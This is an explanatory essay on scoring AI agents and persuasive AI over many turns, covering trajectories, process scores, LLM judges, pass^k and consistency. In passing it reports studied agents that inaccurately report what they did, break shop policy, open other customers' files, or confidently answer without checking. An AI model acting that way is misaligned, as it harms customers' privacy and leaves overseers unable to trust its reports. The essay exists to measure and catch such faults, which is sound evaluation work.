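# Evaluating AI agents and AI persuasion over many turns

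## Turns, trajectories and endpoints

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions, or sends a series of messages, to reach a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, and it can often use tools to do things like search a database, run code or make a payment. Companies use agents for customer service and programming. Researchers have also had agents argue with people about politics or ask people for donations. The term has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast OpenAI's emphasis on the system finishing tasks independently with Anthropic's emphasis on the model directing its own steps.

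Tests of agents mostly measure the final outcome, such as whether the customer got the refund or whether the person's opinion moved. These tests are quick to run and make agents easy to compare, but two agents with the same final score may have behaved very differently along the way. Evaluation over many turns records the whole interaction and scores that too. It requires some vocabulary, about half of which can be explained using the example of a customer with a broken kettle.

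### A refund by way of the wrong file

Maria Lopez asks an online shop for a refund because her kettle arrived broken. The shop's agent searches the customer files for her name, and the database returns the file of a different Maria Lopez, with that woman's address and past orders. The agent finds no kettle there, so it asks Maria for her order number, which she gives. The agent opens the right order, which shows a kettle for $38, and refunds $38 to the right card. It tells Maria that the money is on its way, and she thanks it.

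A turn is one message or action by the agent together with the response to it. This exchange has five: the search and the file that came back; the question and the order number; the second lookup and the order; the refund and the payment system's confirmation; and the closing message and the thanks. Researchers count turns in different ways, so "ten turns" means little unless the unit is known. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, count a message from the person plus the reply to it as one turn, which would give Maria's conversation two turns with her thanks left over. The counts differ much more when the agent uses tools heavily. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) represents an interaction as a user's message followed by a long string of actions and results before the user writes again.

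A run is one complete attempt at a task, or one complete conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial", and "episode" and "round" are also common. The trajectory is the ordered record of everything said, done and measured during a run. It has to include the responses the agent receives as well as its own output, because *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that what the environment sends back influences what the model does next. In Maria's case, the wrong file appears near the start of the trajectory and explains why the agent later asked for an order number.

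An endpoint score uses only the state at the end of a run, or the difference between the start and the end. The state can differ from the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may well write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built an endpoint score of this kind for simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. They wrote each task so that it has exactly one correct final database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual database with the correct one, and it also checks that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

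$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

A run passes only if both checks pass.

The kettle run would pass because the right sum went to the right card, Maria got her answer, and opening the other woman's file didn't change the database. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) sort an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the user, of which only writes change the state of the environment. The final database is therefore the same however many strangers' files the agent opened. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their score has gaps of this sort. A pass may be necessary for success but not sufficient, since an agent could issue a return without first getting the customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

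A process score uses what happened during the run. Cao and colleagues check, among other things, whether the account the agent refers to belongs to the logged-in customer, and whether the agent exposes personal data, follows the shop's policy, and accurately reports what it did. A check that compared every opened file with the customer's identity would fail the kettle run at its first turn.

The choice of checks affects which errors a test catches. Anthropic sketches a refund test that looks for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. An agent that opened the wrong file first and verified Maria's identity afterwards could probably still pass, because the test lists required actions but no forbidden ones.

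### An opinion on a scale from 0 to 100

Some agents try to change a person's mind, an outcome that researchers can't check by inspecting a database at the end. The persuader is the party trying to change a belief or action, and the target is the party whose belief or action the researchers measure. Suppose an agent tries to persuade a resident called Ana to agree with the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Ana rates her agreement from 0 to 100, giving 40 before the conversation and 57 after it.

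Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, turn two such ratings into a persuasion delta:

$$\text{persuasion delta} = (b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}) \cdot s$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{post}}$ are the ratings before and after, and $s$ is 1 if the persuader argues for the statement and −1 if it argues against. A positive delta means the rating moved in the persuader's direction. Ana's delta is +17. If she had started at 70 and the agent had opposed the charge, a fall to 55 would count as +15 and a rise to 75 as −5. In the experiments of Moore and colleagues, the persuader supports the statement if the first rating is 50 or below and opposes it otherwise, so the rating always has room to move by at least half the scale in the persuader's direction.

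The persuasion delta is an endpoint score. If the researchers also ask for a rating after every message from the persuader, they get a belief trajectory, which in Ana's case might run 40, 42, 41, 58, 57. (Asking people the same question over and over has problems of its own.)

A delta of +17 does not by itself show that the agent persuaded Ana. People seldom give exactly the same rating twice, and she might have come to agree more with the statement just by thinking about it. To allow for this, researchers give other people a control conversation on an unrelated subject. Moore and colleagues might have a participant rate the claim that social media are making people stupid and then discuss whether dogs are better than cats. Hackenburg and colleagues use a neutral chat on a non-political topic. If the agent's targets move 12 points on average and the people in the control conversation move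 3, the effect is 9 points.

That figure describes a difference between two groups. We cannot use it to work out how much of Ana's own 17 points the agent caused, because nobody observed what would have happened if she had spent the same 15 minutes talking about dogs.

### What "robust influence" can mean

People who worry about persuasive agents and people who want to build them both want to know whether the agents' influence is robust, but they may mean different things by the word. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, follow engineering usage, in which an agent is robust if it performs about as well when conditions change, such as when a tool times out or a user words the request differently. They distinguish this from consistency, which is getting the same result again under identical conditions. Moore and colleagues use the word differently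 when they warn that endpoint measures can hide whether a system is "robust across turns" or gained from "a few brittle moments". In ordinary speech, a robust change of mind is one that lasts.

Apart from changed conditions, the phrase covers three questions. The first is whether the effect would appear again if the run were repeated. If not, it was lucky. The second is whether the effect lasts. One that fades within the conversation or soon after it is real but brief. The third is whether the movement came gradually over the conversation or nearly all at one turn.

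Knowing the answer to one of these questions doesn't help you answer the other two. In the table, four invented residents each talk to a different agent. All four go from 40 to 57, so they have the same persuasion delta. The last two columns give each agent's average effect on 500 other residents, measured against a control group.

| Resident | Rating before, then after each of four turns | Own rating a month later | Average effect on 500 others, same day | Average effect on the 500, a month later |
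|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40, 42, 41, 58, 57 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 40, 56, 57, 58, 57 | 41 | +15 | +1 |
| Chloe | 40, 45, 49, 53, 57 | 55 | +16 | +13 |
| Dev | 40, 44, 49, 52, 57 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a change of mind lasts is separate from whether an agent can produce it reliably. Ana's agent needed an example of a dangerous road and happened to pick the one her son cycles along to school. Her change of mind lasted, and she still thinks about the road a month later, but the agent was lucky and persuades no one else. Ben's agent opens every conversation with the same striking comparison of journey times. Nearly everyone changes their view at once, but nearly everyone has forgotten the comparison a month later. Chloe's agent builds a case piece by piece, which persuades most people, and the effect mostly lasts. Dev was in an agreeable mood that afternoon, so he gave a little ground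 in every turn of the conversation, then drifted back to his original view.

Retention is the share of the immediate effect, measured against a control group, that remains at a later measurement. It is 1/15, or about 7%, for Ben's agent and 13/16, or about 81%, for Chloe's. It is undefined for Ana's agent because there was no average effect to retain, even if Ana firmly holds her new opinion.

The shape of one trajectory doesn't show whether a result is fragile, because a result that depends on a single turn is fragile only if that turn is unlikely to recur. Ben's agent gets its jump in almost every conversation, whereas Dev's steady climb, which looks more reliable, was chance.

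### The evidence each question needs

Testing whether a behavior recurs takes repeated runs, because language models generate text partly at random and the same agent can take a different path through the same task each time. For the kettle task, evaluators can restore the database and start over as often as the budget allows. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish consistent outcomes from consistent trajectories. For example, an agent might well send Maria the right refund in all ten runs but open a stranger's file in four of them.

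Unlike a database, Ana cannot be reset to her state before the conversation, so the evaluation has to use new residents in place of repeat runs with her. This changes the question slightly, from whether Ana would move again to whether the agent moves people like her. It also makes the average ambiguous, since an effect of +5 could mean that everyone moved five points or that one person in four moved twenty and the rest didn't move.

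To measure whether a change in opinion persists, researchers have to follow up with participants later. Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted their participants months after the conversations and had them rate the same policy statements again. The control group needs the later measurement too, since opinions about a traffic charge will drift with the news, petrol prices and what the neighbours say. With only a later rating from Ana, an evaluator can't separate the remaining effect of the conversation from the effects of everything else that happened to her that month.

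To measure spread, researchers need data from every turn. For persuasion, that means a rating after each message, and for the shop's agent, a log of each action and its result. They then have to look at the runs one by one before averaging them. If one resident's rating jumps 20 points at the first turn, another's at the second, another's at the third and another's at the fourth, the average rises by a smooth 5 points a turn. That looks much like Chloe's trajectory, even though none of the four ratings rose gradually. Timing is also only a rough guide to causes. A rating that rises after the third message may be due more to an argument in the second that took time to have an effect.

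A single trajectory, however detailed, can be used to answer only the question of spread, and only for that run. It can show a change that fades before the conversation ends, but not whether a rating that holds up to the last turn will last for days afterward. Moore and colleagues, who ask for a rating after every message, leave the durability of the changes to future work. The kettle log is also limited to one run. It shows that the refund depended on Maria's order number, which the agent asked for at the second turn. Only more runs can show whether the agent would ask for it next time or pick the first Maria Lopez in the files.

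## What a process score adds to the final result

Scoring the kettle run turn by turn costs money. Somebody has to write the checks, or pay for a second language model to read every log, whereas comparing two databases at the end costs next to nothing. The argument for paying goes roughly like this:

1. Agents can reach the same endpoint by different trajectories.
2. The differences matter for something we care about.
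3. A process score detects them.
4. The score tells us more than the outcome and the cost of the run already do.

There is less evidence for the later items on the list. Few people dispute that trajectories differ, but Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* that no earlier work had measured what a process score adds when the evaluator already has the outcome and the cost.

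### Many paths to one endpoint

That different trajectories can share an endpoint is partly a matter of arithmetic. *TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents improve during an attempt, includes a short proof about success rates. If $\delta_k$ is the gain in success rate at step $k$, the final success rate, counted from the starting level, is

$$SR_{\text{final}} = \sum_k \delta_k$$

and a sum stays the same when its terms change places. An agent that solves 30 tasks out of 100 at its first step and 10 more at its fifth ends on 40%, and so does an agent that solves 10 and then 30. *TIDE* separates the two by giving each gain a weight that depends on when it comes. A weighted sum has ties of its own, though. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for three steps, a gain of 20 points at the second step scores the same as 10 points at the first and 10 at the third. Any single number for a trajectory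 throws some of the trajectory away.

Real agents with nearly equal scores can behave differently. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions that need tools. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both had 53% overall accuracy, and Qwen-72B had 52%. The researchers also planted fake tools that returned an error, to see what the agents would do next. Averaged across four LLM judges (language models that score another model's work), GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B found a sensible alternative about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for o3-mini. But o3-mini hardly ever made a claim in its reasoning that the evidence so far didn't support.

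### When the path matters, and when it doesn't

The path an agent takes can matter in itself. The woman whose address the shop's agent opened has lost some privacy whether or not Maria gets her $38. The path can also be a sign of a later problem, as when a programming agent arrives haphazardly at a patch that passes the tests but breaks next month. The second kind of case needs evidence that the first doesn't. Checking whether an agent opened a stranger's file is justified without showing that this predicts anything, but a score for messy programming is worth having only if messy programming is associated with worse software.

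Cao and colleagues measured how often paths go wrong in the first way. They counted a successful run on τ-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks, only if it also passed six yes-or-no checks. The agent had to follow the shop's or airline's policy, describe that policy accurately, report data accurately, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the runs τ-bench scored as successes failed at least one check. The checks also changed how the models ranked. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking 68% to 61% on the ordinary score but lost 16% to 27% on the stricter one. The stricter score counts every violation equally, so misquoting a rule lowers an agent's score as much as giving a forbidden refund.

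*AgentLens* (2026) illustrates the second way with agents that fix bugs in real software. It classes 10.7% of the passing runs as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent produced a correct patch through a weak process, such as brute-force trial and error. The share ranges from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. The label describes how the run went and doesn't imply that the agent would fail on a second attempt.

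One objection to scoring the process is that for many tasks only the outcome matters. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the dead ends before it matter only for their computing cost. Scoring the path can also penalize agents for harmless differences. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a rule requiring a refund agent to take its steps in one fixed order. On scripted runs, the rule caught all 50 faults of the kind it was meant for and raised no false alarms. When a language model acted as the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that ended correctly and broke none of the eight other rules. In nearly all of the 27, the agent escalated a case more than once, which seems harmless. But in 17 it escalated without first checking whether the customer was eligible, and whether that is a fault depends on how much the shop cares about the check when no money is paid out.

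We think the reply is right wherever the endpoint covers everything the evaluator wants. Where it doesn't, the reply suggests an easier fix, which is to improve the endpoint. A shop that cares who opens its customers' files can add the access log to the state that the test compares at the end. Process scores are most useful when a complete endpoint would take too much work, arrive too late, or require a list of everything that could go wrong. Endpoint checks can also fail agents for harmless differences. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out a legitimate way of handling the request, so the database comparison failed agents that used it.

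### Checking the log against a contract

One way to score an agent's process is to write down what a proper run must contain and have a program check the log against it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) calls this written part a contract. It lists which records the agent must consult, which ones the person in question was allowed to see, and which existed at the relevant time. A program drafts the contract from an observed run, and a human corrects it. For example, if the question is whether anyone wrote a report after an incident, an agent that answers "no" gets full credit only if it looked where the report would be.

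Each run gets a score for the answer and a score for the trajectory, which combine as

$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{traj}})(1 - v)^2$$

where the $w$ terms are weights and $v$ is the rate at which the agent broke access or time limits. For questions about whether something is absent, the weights are 0.3 for the answer and 0.7 for the trajectory.

In Flynt's leading example, an agent had to find out whether somebody at a simulated company had created a certain wiki page. It answered no, fluently and confidently, without opening the page. Two LLM judges that read the question and the answer gave it 0.90 and 0.85. Under the contract, it scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the trajectory, or 0.191 overall. The example shows the risk of using LLM judges that have no record to check against. It is weaker evidence for scoring the trajectory, because the page did exist and a comparison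 with the answer key would have caught the error without any log. The test was also small, with one model answering 96 questions about an invented company.

### Having a language model score the steps

Contracts take work to write, and they cover only what their writers thought to include. The alternative is to have an LLM judge read the trajectory. TRACE, a framework Kim and colleagues built for this, first organizes the log into an "evidence bank" that records the tool, input and output of every call. The judge then scores the trajectory on three criteria.

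Efficiency is the share of the evidence that the agent needed:

$$\text{Eff} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_{\min}|}{|\mathcal{E}_n|}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_n$ is all the evidence in the bank and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest part of it that the judge thinks is enough to reach the final answer. The kettle run has three entries: the search by name, the order lookup and the refund. Only the last two were necessary, so its efficiency is 2/3. This score counts the wrong file as a wasted step but doesn't show that it was a breach of privacy. Hallucination is the share of steps at which the agent's stated reasoning contains a claim that the earlier evidence doesn't support, even if the claim is true. Adaptivity is the share of tool failures after which the agent acknowledges the failure and tries a sensible alternative.

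To test the judge, Kim and colleagues inserted useless steps and unsupported claims into good trajectories and counted how many steps the judge labelled correctly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the evidence bank raised accuracy on useless steps to 94%, from 81% when the judge saw only the plain log. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 56% to 70%. On a second dataset, only the small model gained much, and the larger models' accuracy changed by less than two points. An agent's process scores should not be read without its overall accuracy. Mistral-7B, one of the agents tested, had an almost perfect record on hallucination but an overall accuracy of under 2%, because it tended to give up before it could claim anything.

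In *TRACE*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a different framework with the same name, for agents that do long research tasks. They deal with the Mistral problem by multiplying three terms: 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer, a measure of efficiency, and a measure of how well the agent grounded its claims and recovered from misleading information. An agent that gives up scores 0. Because this process score includes the outcome, a high score can't show how much we learn from the agent's path beyond the outcome itself.

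### Whether LLM judges notice the faults

If an LLM judge flags 60% of faulty runs and 60% of good runs, its flags don't help tell them apart. Mohammadi's test measures how well a judge separates the two. A script plays a refund agent that does everything correctly, and a program then changes one step, for example by removing the eligibility check before a refund. Each faulty run is therefore paired with a correct version of the same run. The measure, paired discrimination, is the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on the correct versions.

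Four of the six kinds of fault leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; "14B" for short) that read only the customer's request and the reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. Its paired discrimination was necessarily zero, because it read the same text for the faulty and clean versions of each run. When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole log and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

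That result is about as good as it could be, but the test included only 100 clean runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only one real run in twenty had a fault, nearly half of the flags would be false. The result also depends on the judge model and its instructions. An 8B judge with the same instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. A 14B judge that could see every step but was asked to assess the reply had a paired discrimination of 0.69 on the faults that a step-by-step check separated perfectly.

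The 14B judge was also bad at checking the reply against the log. Mohammadi added invented promises to some replies, using four different sentences. The judge caught the sentence about an apology voucher 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three only once in 42 times overall. It also did worse on faults that arose on their own than on planted ones. When a language model ran the refund desk, 13 of its 60 runs went wrong, all by stopping too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same setup.

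Larger judges may well do better. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as their judge and reviewed all 131 successes that it had marked as corrupt in the airline tasks. They confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the agent, so few of the flags were false. Because they reviewed only flagged runs, this check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

### The test against outcome and cost

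Suppose a judge does read trajectories well. An evaluator may still learn nothing from it, if runs that look bad to the judge are the same runs that failed or took too long. Yan and colleagues set out to measure what is left over. They define the incremental value of a process score $S$ as

$$\Delta(S) = m(E \mid T, C, S) - m(E \mid T, C)$$

where $T$ is the visible outcome, $C$ is the cost, and $E$ is some later consequence that neither the agent nor the judge can see. The function $m$ measures how well one can predict $E$ from the things after the bar. So the formula compares two predictions of the hidden consequence, one with the process score and one without.

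Each of their agents got a copy of a Python project with a known bug, a description of the bug, and up to 14 actions to write a test that fails because of it. Such a test is useful later because it should start to pass once somebody fixes the bug. The agents were open-weight models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and they produced 1,255 trajectories on 158 tasks from seven projects. The visible outcome was whether the finished test failed, passed or didn't run on the buggy code. Resource use was the amount of text, the time and the number of turns.

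Yan and colleagues measured the hidden consequence using the real fix, which they had kept from both the agent and the judge. A test met the standard if it failed on the buggy code, passed after the fix, gave the same result when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code. Only 16.6% of the trajectories produced a test that met this standard. The visible outcome was a poor guide, because only 208 of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the buggy code failed for the right reason.

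An LLM judge then read each trajectory and rated the work from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average rating became the process score. For each project, the researchers predicted which trajectories met the hidden standard using data from the other projects. They report the results as AUC, the chance that the prediction ranks a trajectory that met the standard above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the visible outcome and the cost together, without any judge, reached an AUC of 0.826.

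| Judge | AUC of its score alone | Gain over outcome and cost (95% interval) | Gain once eight counts are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.642 | +0.014 (−0.011 to +0.050) | +0.010 |
| 8B | 0.676 | +0.020 (−0.014 to +0.060) | +0.006 |
| 14B | 0.665 | +0.023 (−0.006 to +0.065) | +0.008 |
| 14B, reasoning before it scores | 0.700 | +0.018 (−0.012 to +0.057) | +0.010 |
| 32B | 0.728 | +0.050 (+0.013 to +0.095) | +0.020 |

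All four smaller judges could tell good trajectories from bad ones to some extent, but none added anything clearly above zero. The 14B judge mostly measured things that the outcome and the cost had already captured. Noise in the scoring doesn't seem to be the reason, since this judge gave much the same ratings when it scored the runs again. The smaller judges may still add a little, because the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 0.024 or more. The 32B judge raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.876, so about five more pairs in every hundred came out in the right order.

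Yan and colleagues then added eight simple counts to the baseline, including how many files the agent read, how many searches it made and whether it ever ran its own test. The gain from the 32B judge fell to 0.020, and they conclude that counting recovers most of what the judge provides. We are not sure that it does, because the counts barely improved the baseline, from 0.826 to 0.827. The gain shrank because the prediction that included the judge's score got worse, falling from 0.876 to 0.847. If the counts contained the judge's information, the baseline should have risen towards 0.876. The eight extra variables may simply have made the predictions worse on unfamiliar projects. Either way, the counts are easy to log.

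The intervals depend on the resampling method. If the prediction model stays fixed while the tasks vary, the intervals for both gains from the 32B judge are above zero. The stricter method refits the model for every resample. With that method, the interval for the 0.050 gain widens but stays above zero, as in the table, while the interval for the 0.020 gain runs from −0.001 to +0.048.

The gain also varied widely around the average, depending on the agent. The 32B judge added 0.110 on the 4B agent's trajectories, but only 0.020 on the 8B agent's and 0.012 on the 14B agent's, neither clearly above zero. Outcome and cost predicted little for the 4B agent (an AUC of 0.652, against more than 0.83 for the other two), so the judge could add more. This fits the reply about outcomes rather well, because a process score is less useful when the endpoint is better.

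### What the judge sees

When Yan and colleagues told the 32B judge how the finished test had run on the buggy code, the AUC of its score alone rose by 0.103, from 0.728 to 0.831. But the evaluator already knew the visible outcome, and the score's gain over outcome and cost hardly changed, going from 0.050 to 0.056. Letting the judge see the result, which Yan and colleagues say is a default in existing test software, can therefore make a process score look much better than it is. Showing the judge the real fix made no clear difference, and neither did hiding everything the tools had returned.

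It is also unclear whether the 32B judge was scoring the process, because it read the finished test as well. Of its five ratings, the one for how specific the test was to the bug helped most, and the one for how well the agent recovered from mistakes added nothing. Some of the gain may therefore come from evaluating the finished test a second time. However, ratings based on only the first four actions also improved the predictions, which is some evidence that the judge was scoring the process. When Yan and colleagues ran the same analysis on the TRACE scores of Kim and colleagues, the gain was −0.006. TRACE can measure wasted steps accurately and still not help here if wasted steps have little to do with the quality of the test.

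These results come from one kind of task, and 91% of the tests that met the hidden standard came from two of the seven projects. The models are small and open-weight. The experiment does not show where between 14B and 32B the gain begins, whether size causes it, or what a far larger commercial model would add as a judge. A second family of models showed a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.049 for a 27B judge and almost none for smaller ones.

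The method would also work for other agents, but each use needs its own hidden consequence. For the shop, it might be whether the customer has to write in again within a month, which neither the agent nor the judge could know when the run ended.

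## Reliable and lucky success over repeated runs and successive turns

A process score describes only the run it was computed from. An evaluator would need more runs to learn whether the shop's agent would handle the kettle refund properly again, and longer runs to learn whether it would have kept to the right answer if Maria had argued for another ten messages.

### At least once, or every time

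Researchers usually summarize repeated runs of a task with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from tests of programming models, where a developer can generate several versions of a program and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024, along with the benchmark τ-bench, to measure how reliably an agent behaves. Even agents built on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of its tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

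Suppose two shop agents both succeed in 70% of their runs. One, the erratic agent, has a 70% chance of success on every task. The other, the specialist, always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 70% | over 99.9% | 5.8% |
| Specialist | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The erratic agent has a $1 - 0.3^8$ chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs and a $0.7^8$ chance of succeeding in all eight. The specialist's figures are the same for any number of runs k, because rerunning a task never changes its result. Which agent is better depends on what happens after a failure. If a program can check the result and start over, the erratic agent eventually completes nearly every task. Otherwise, the shop would probably prefer the specialist, since after a few weeks the staff would know which requests to handle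 themselves.

The pass^8 metric measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at the same request, which is easily mistaken for the chance of satisfying eight customers in a row. If eight customers each make a randomly chosen request, either agent has a 5.8% chance of satisfying all of them. The agents differ only when the same request is repeated.

If an evaluator has recorded n runs of a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

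$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the second formula gives the share of k-run groups that contain only successes. The evaluator then averages over the tasks. Both estimates are unbiased for k up to n, which means that their average over many repeats of the whole evaluation approaches the true value. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this result for pass@k and warns against treating pass@k as a forecast. A high pass@k can be a reason to train a model to succeed more often at the first attempt, but it doesn't predict or limit how well the model will do after training.

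Unbiased estimates from a few runs can still be far off. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives an example of 8 successes in 10 runs. The estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^8 of $0.8^8$, or 16.8%. With ten runs, the estimate for a single task can only be 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and an 80% agent gets these results with probabilities of about 32%, 30%, 27% and 11%. The expected estimate is 16.8%, but it takes many tasks for the average to be reliably close to that. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give smoother estimates, but they would be too high, averaging 29% for this agent.

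An evaluator also can't raise the average success rate over all tasks to the eighth power, which would give the specialist 5.8% instead of 70%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that even for one task, this calculation works only if the runs are independent, and often they aren't quite. For instance, if nobody restores the database between runs, one bad run can spoil the next.

### How erratic recent agents are

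Many published results don't include the data needed for these calculations. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, papers often report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others because an earlier check had found errors in them. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in its text generation. To measure outcome consistency, they give each task the score

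$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of its runs that succeeded, and then average the scores over all the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The specialist would score 1 and the erratic agent, given enough runs, 0.16.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks. A broader reliability score, which also covers reworded instructions and how well the agent's confidence matches its results, improved moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy had risen substantially. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Using only five runs per task also inflates the consistency score. The erratic agent would score about 0.33 on average, so true consistency was probably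 even lower than measured.

Rabanser and colleagues find that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be right, but an agent that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score, and small models fail more often.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, includes newer models and found both kinds of agent. It divides its tasks into three groups, A-go, B-divert and C-stop, and gives each agent three attempts per task. On the C-stop tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either every time or never, like the specialist. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on C-stop and steadier on A-go, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. On B-divert, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6-luna, reached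 11%. The benchmark's analysis found that the failures recurred on the same tasks, which suggests that the zeros did not come from erratic agents that each slipped up once in three attempts.

Evaluators can also look at each task separately. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solved in every run, in some runs and in none. The specialist has no tasks in the middle group. With only five runs, though, the erratic agent solves about 17% of its tasks every time by luck. In a test of 100 tasks, about 17 would look consistently solved, but only about 3 of those would get a perfect score again if the evaluator ran them another five times.

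### The best of twenty persuaders

The 17 tasks look better than they are because the evaluator picked them out for their good results. The same thing happens when researchers compare many agents or prompts and report the winner. Suppose 20 persuaders all have exactly the same true effect, moving their targets by 8 points on average, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The measured effects will scatter around 8 by chance. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best persuader will appear to score about

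$$8 + 1.87 \times 3 \approx 13.6$$

That is 70% more than the true effect. The bias comes from choosing a persuader after seeing the results. The measurement of each persuader is unbiased, so an evaluator who had chosen one in advance would get 8 on average. Rankings of individual human persuaders have the same problem.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new people, where its expected score is 8. A larger first test also helps. With nine times as many targets, the standard error falls to 1 and the apparent best to about 9.9. (Simulated people make large samples cheap, but then the estimate is precise only for simulated people.)

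If there is no money for a second test, shrinkage can correct the estimates from the first. It moves each one toward the average of the group:

$$\hat{\theta}_i = \bar{y} + B\,(y_i - \bar{y}), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the measured effect of persuader $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the average over all persuaders, $\sigma$ is the standard error and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects. $B$ is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from real differences between persuaders. To estimate $\tau^2$, researchers take the variance of the measured effects and subtract $\sigma^2$, the part due to chance. If the 20 results have a variance of about 9, chance accounts for all of it, $B$ is 0, and the 13.6 becomes 8. If they have a variance of 18, half of it comes from real differences, $B$ is 0.5, and the 13.6 becomes 10.8.

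Shrinkage can give wrong estimates. With only 20 persuaders who are all equally good, the measured variance will exceed 9 by chance nearly half the time, and the winner's corrected estimate will then still be somewhat too high. The formula also assumes that the true effects roughly follow a bell curve. If one persuader is exceptional and the other 19 are ordinary, its corrected estimate would be well below its true effect, and only a second test would show that.

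### The risk of failure at each turn

A model can be right for a while in a long conversation and then go wrong. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), as described by Li, Krishnan and Padman in *Time-to-Inconsistency* (2025), found that models do markedly worse over several turns than when they get the whole task at once, mainly because their results become more variable. The models settle on an answer too early and then rely on that mistake. More runs can show the variation, but researchers need to measure each turn to find out when the mistakes happen.

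Li and colleagues use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live after a treatment. The hazard $h(t)$ is the probability that a conversation fails at turn $t$, given that it hasn't failed before. Survival $S(t)$ is the probability that it gets past turn $t$ without any failure:

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}(1 - h(u))$$

A model with a hazard of 5% at every turn gets through ten turns without failing in about 60% of conversations ($0.95^{10}$). A model that fails at the first turn in 40% of conversations and never fails later has about the same success rate over ten turns. A short test before deployment would catch the second model's failures but miss most of the first's.

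The hazard can fall over successive turns even if the model isn't getting steadier. Suppose the model has a constant 20% risk of failure per turn on half of the questions and no risk on the other half. The overall hazard is 10% at the first turn but only 2.4% at the tenth, because by then most of the vulnerable conversations have already failed.

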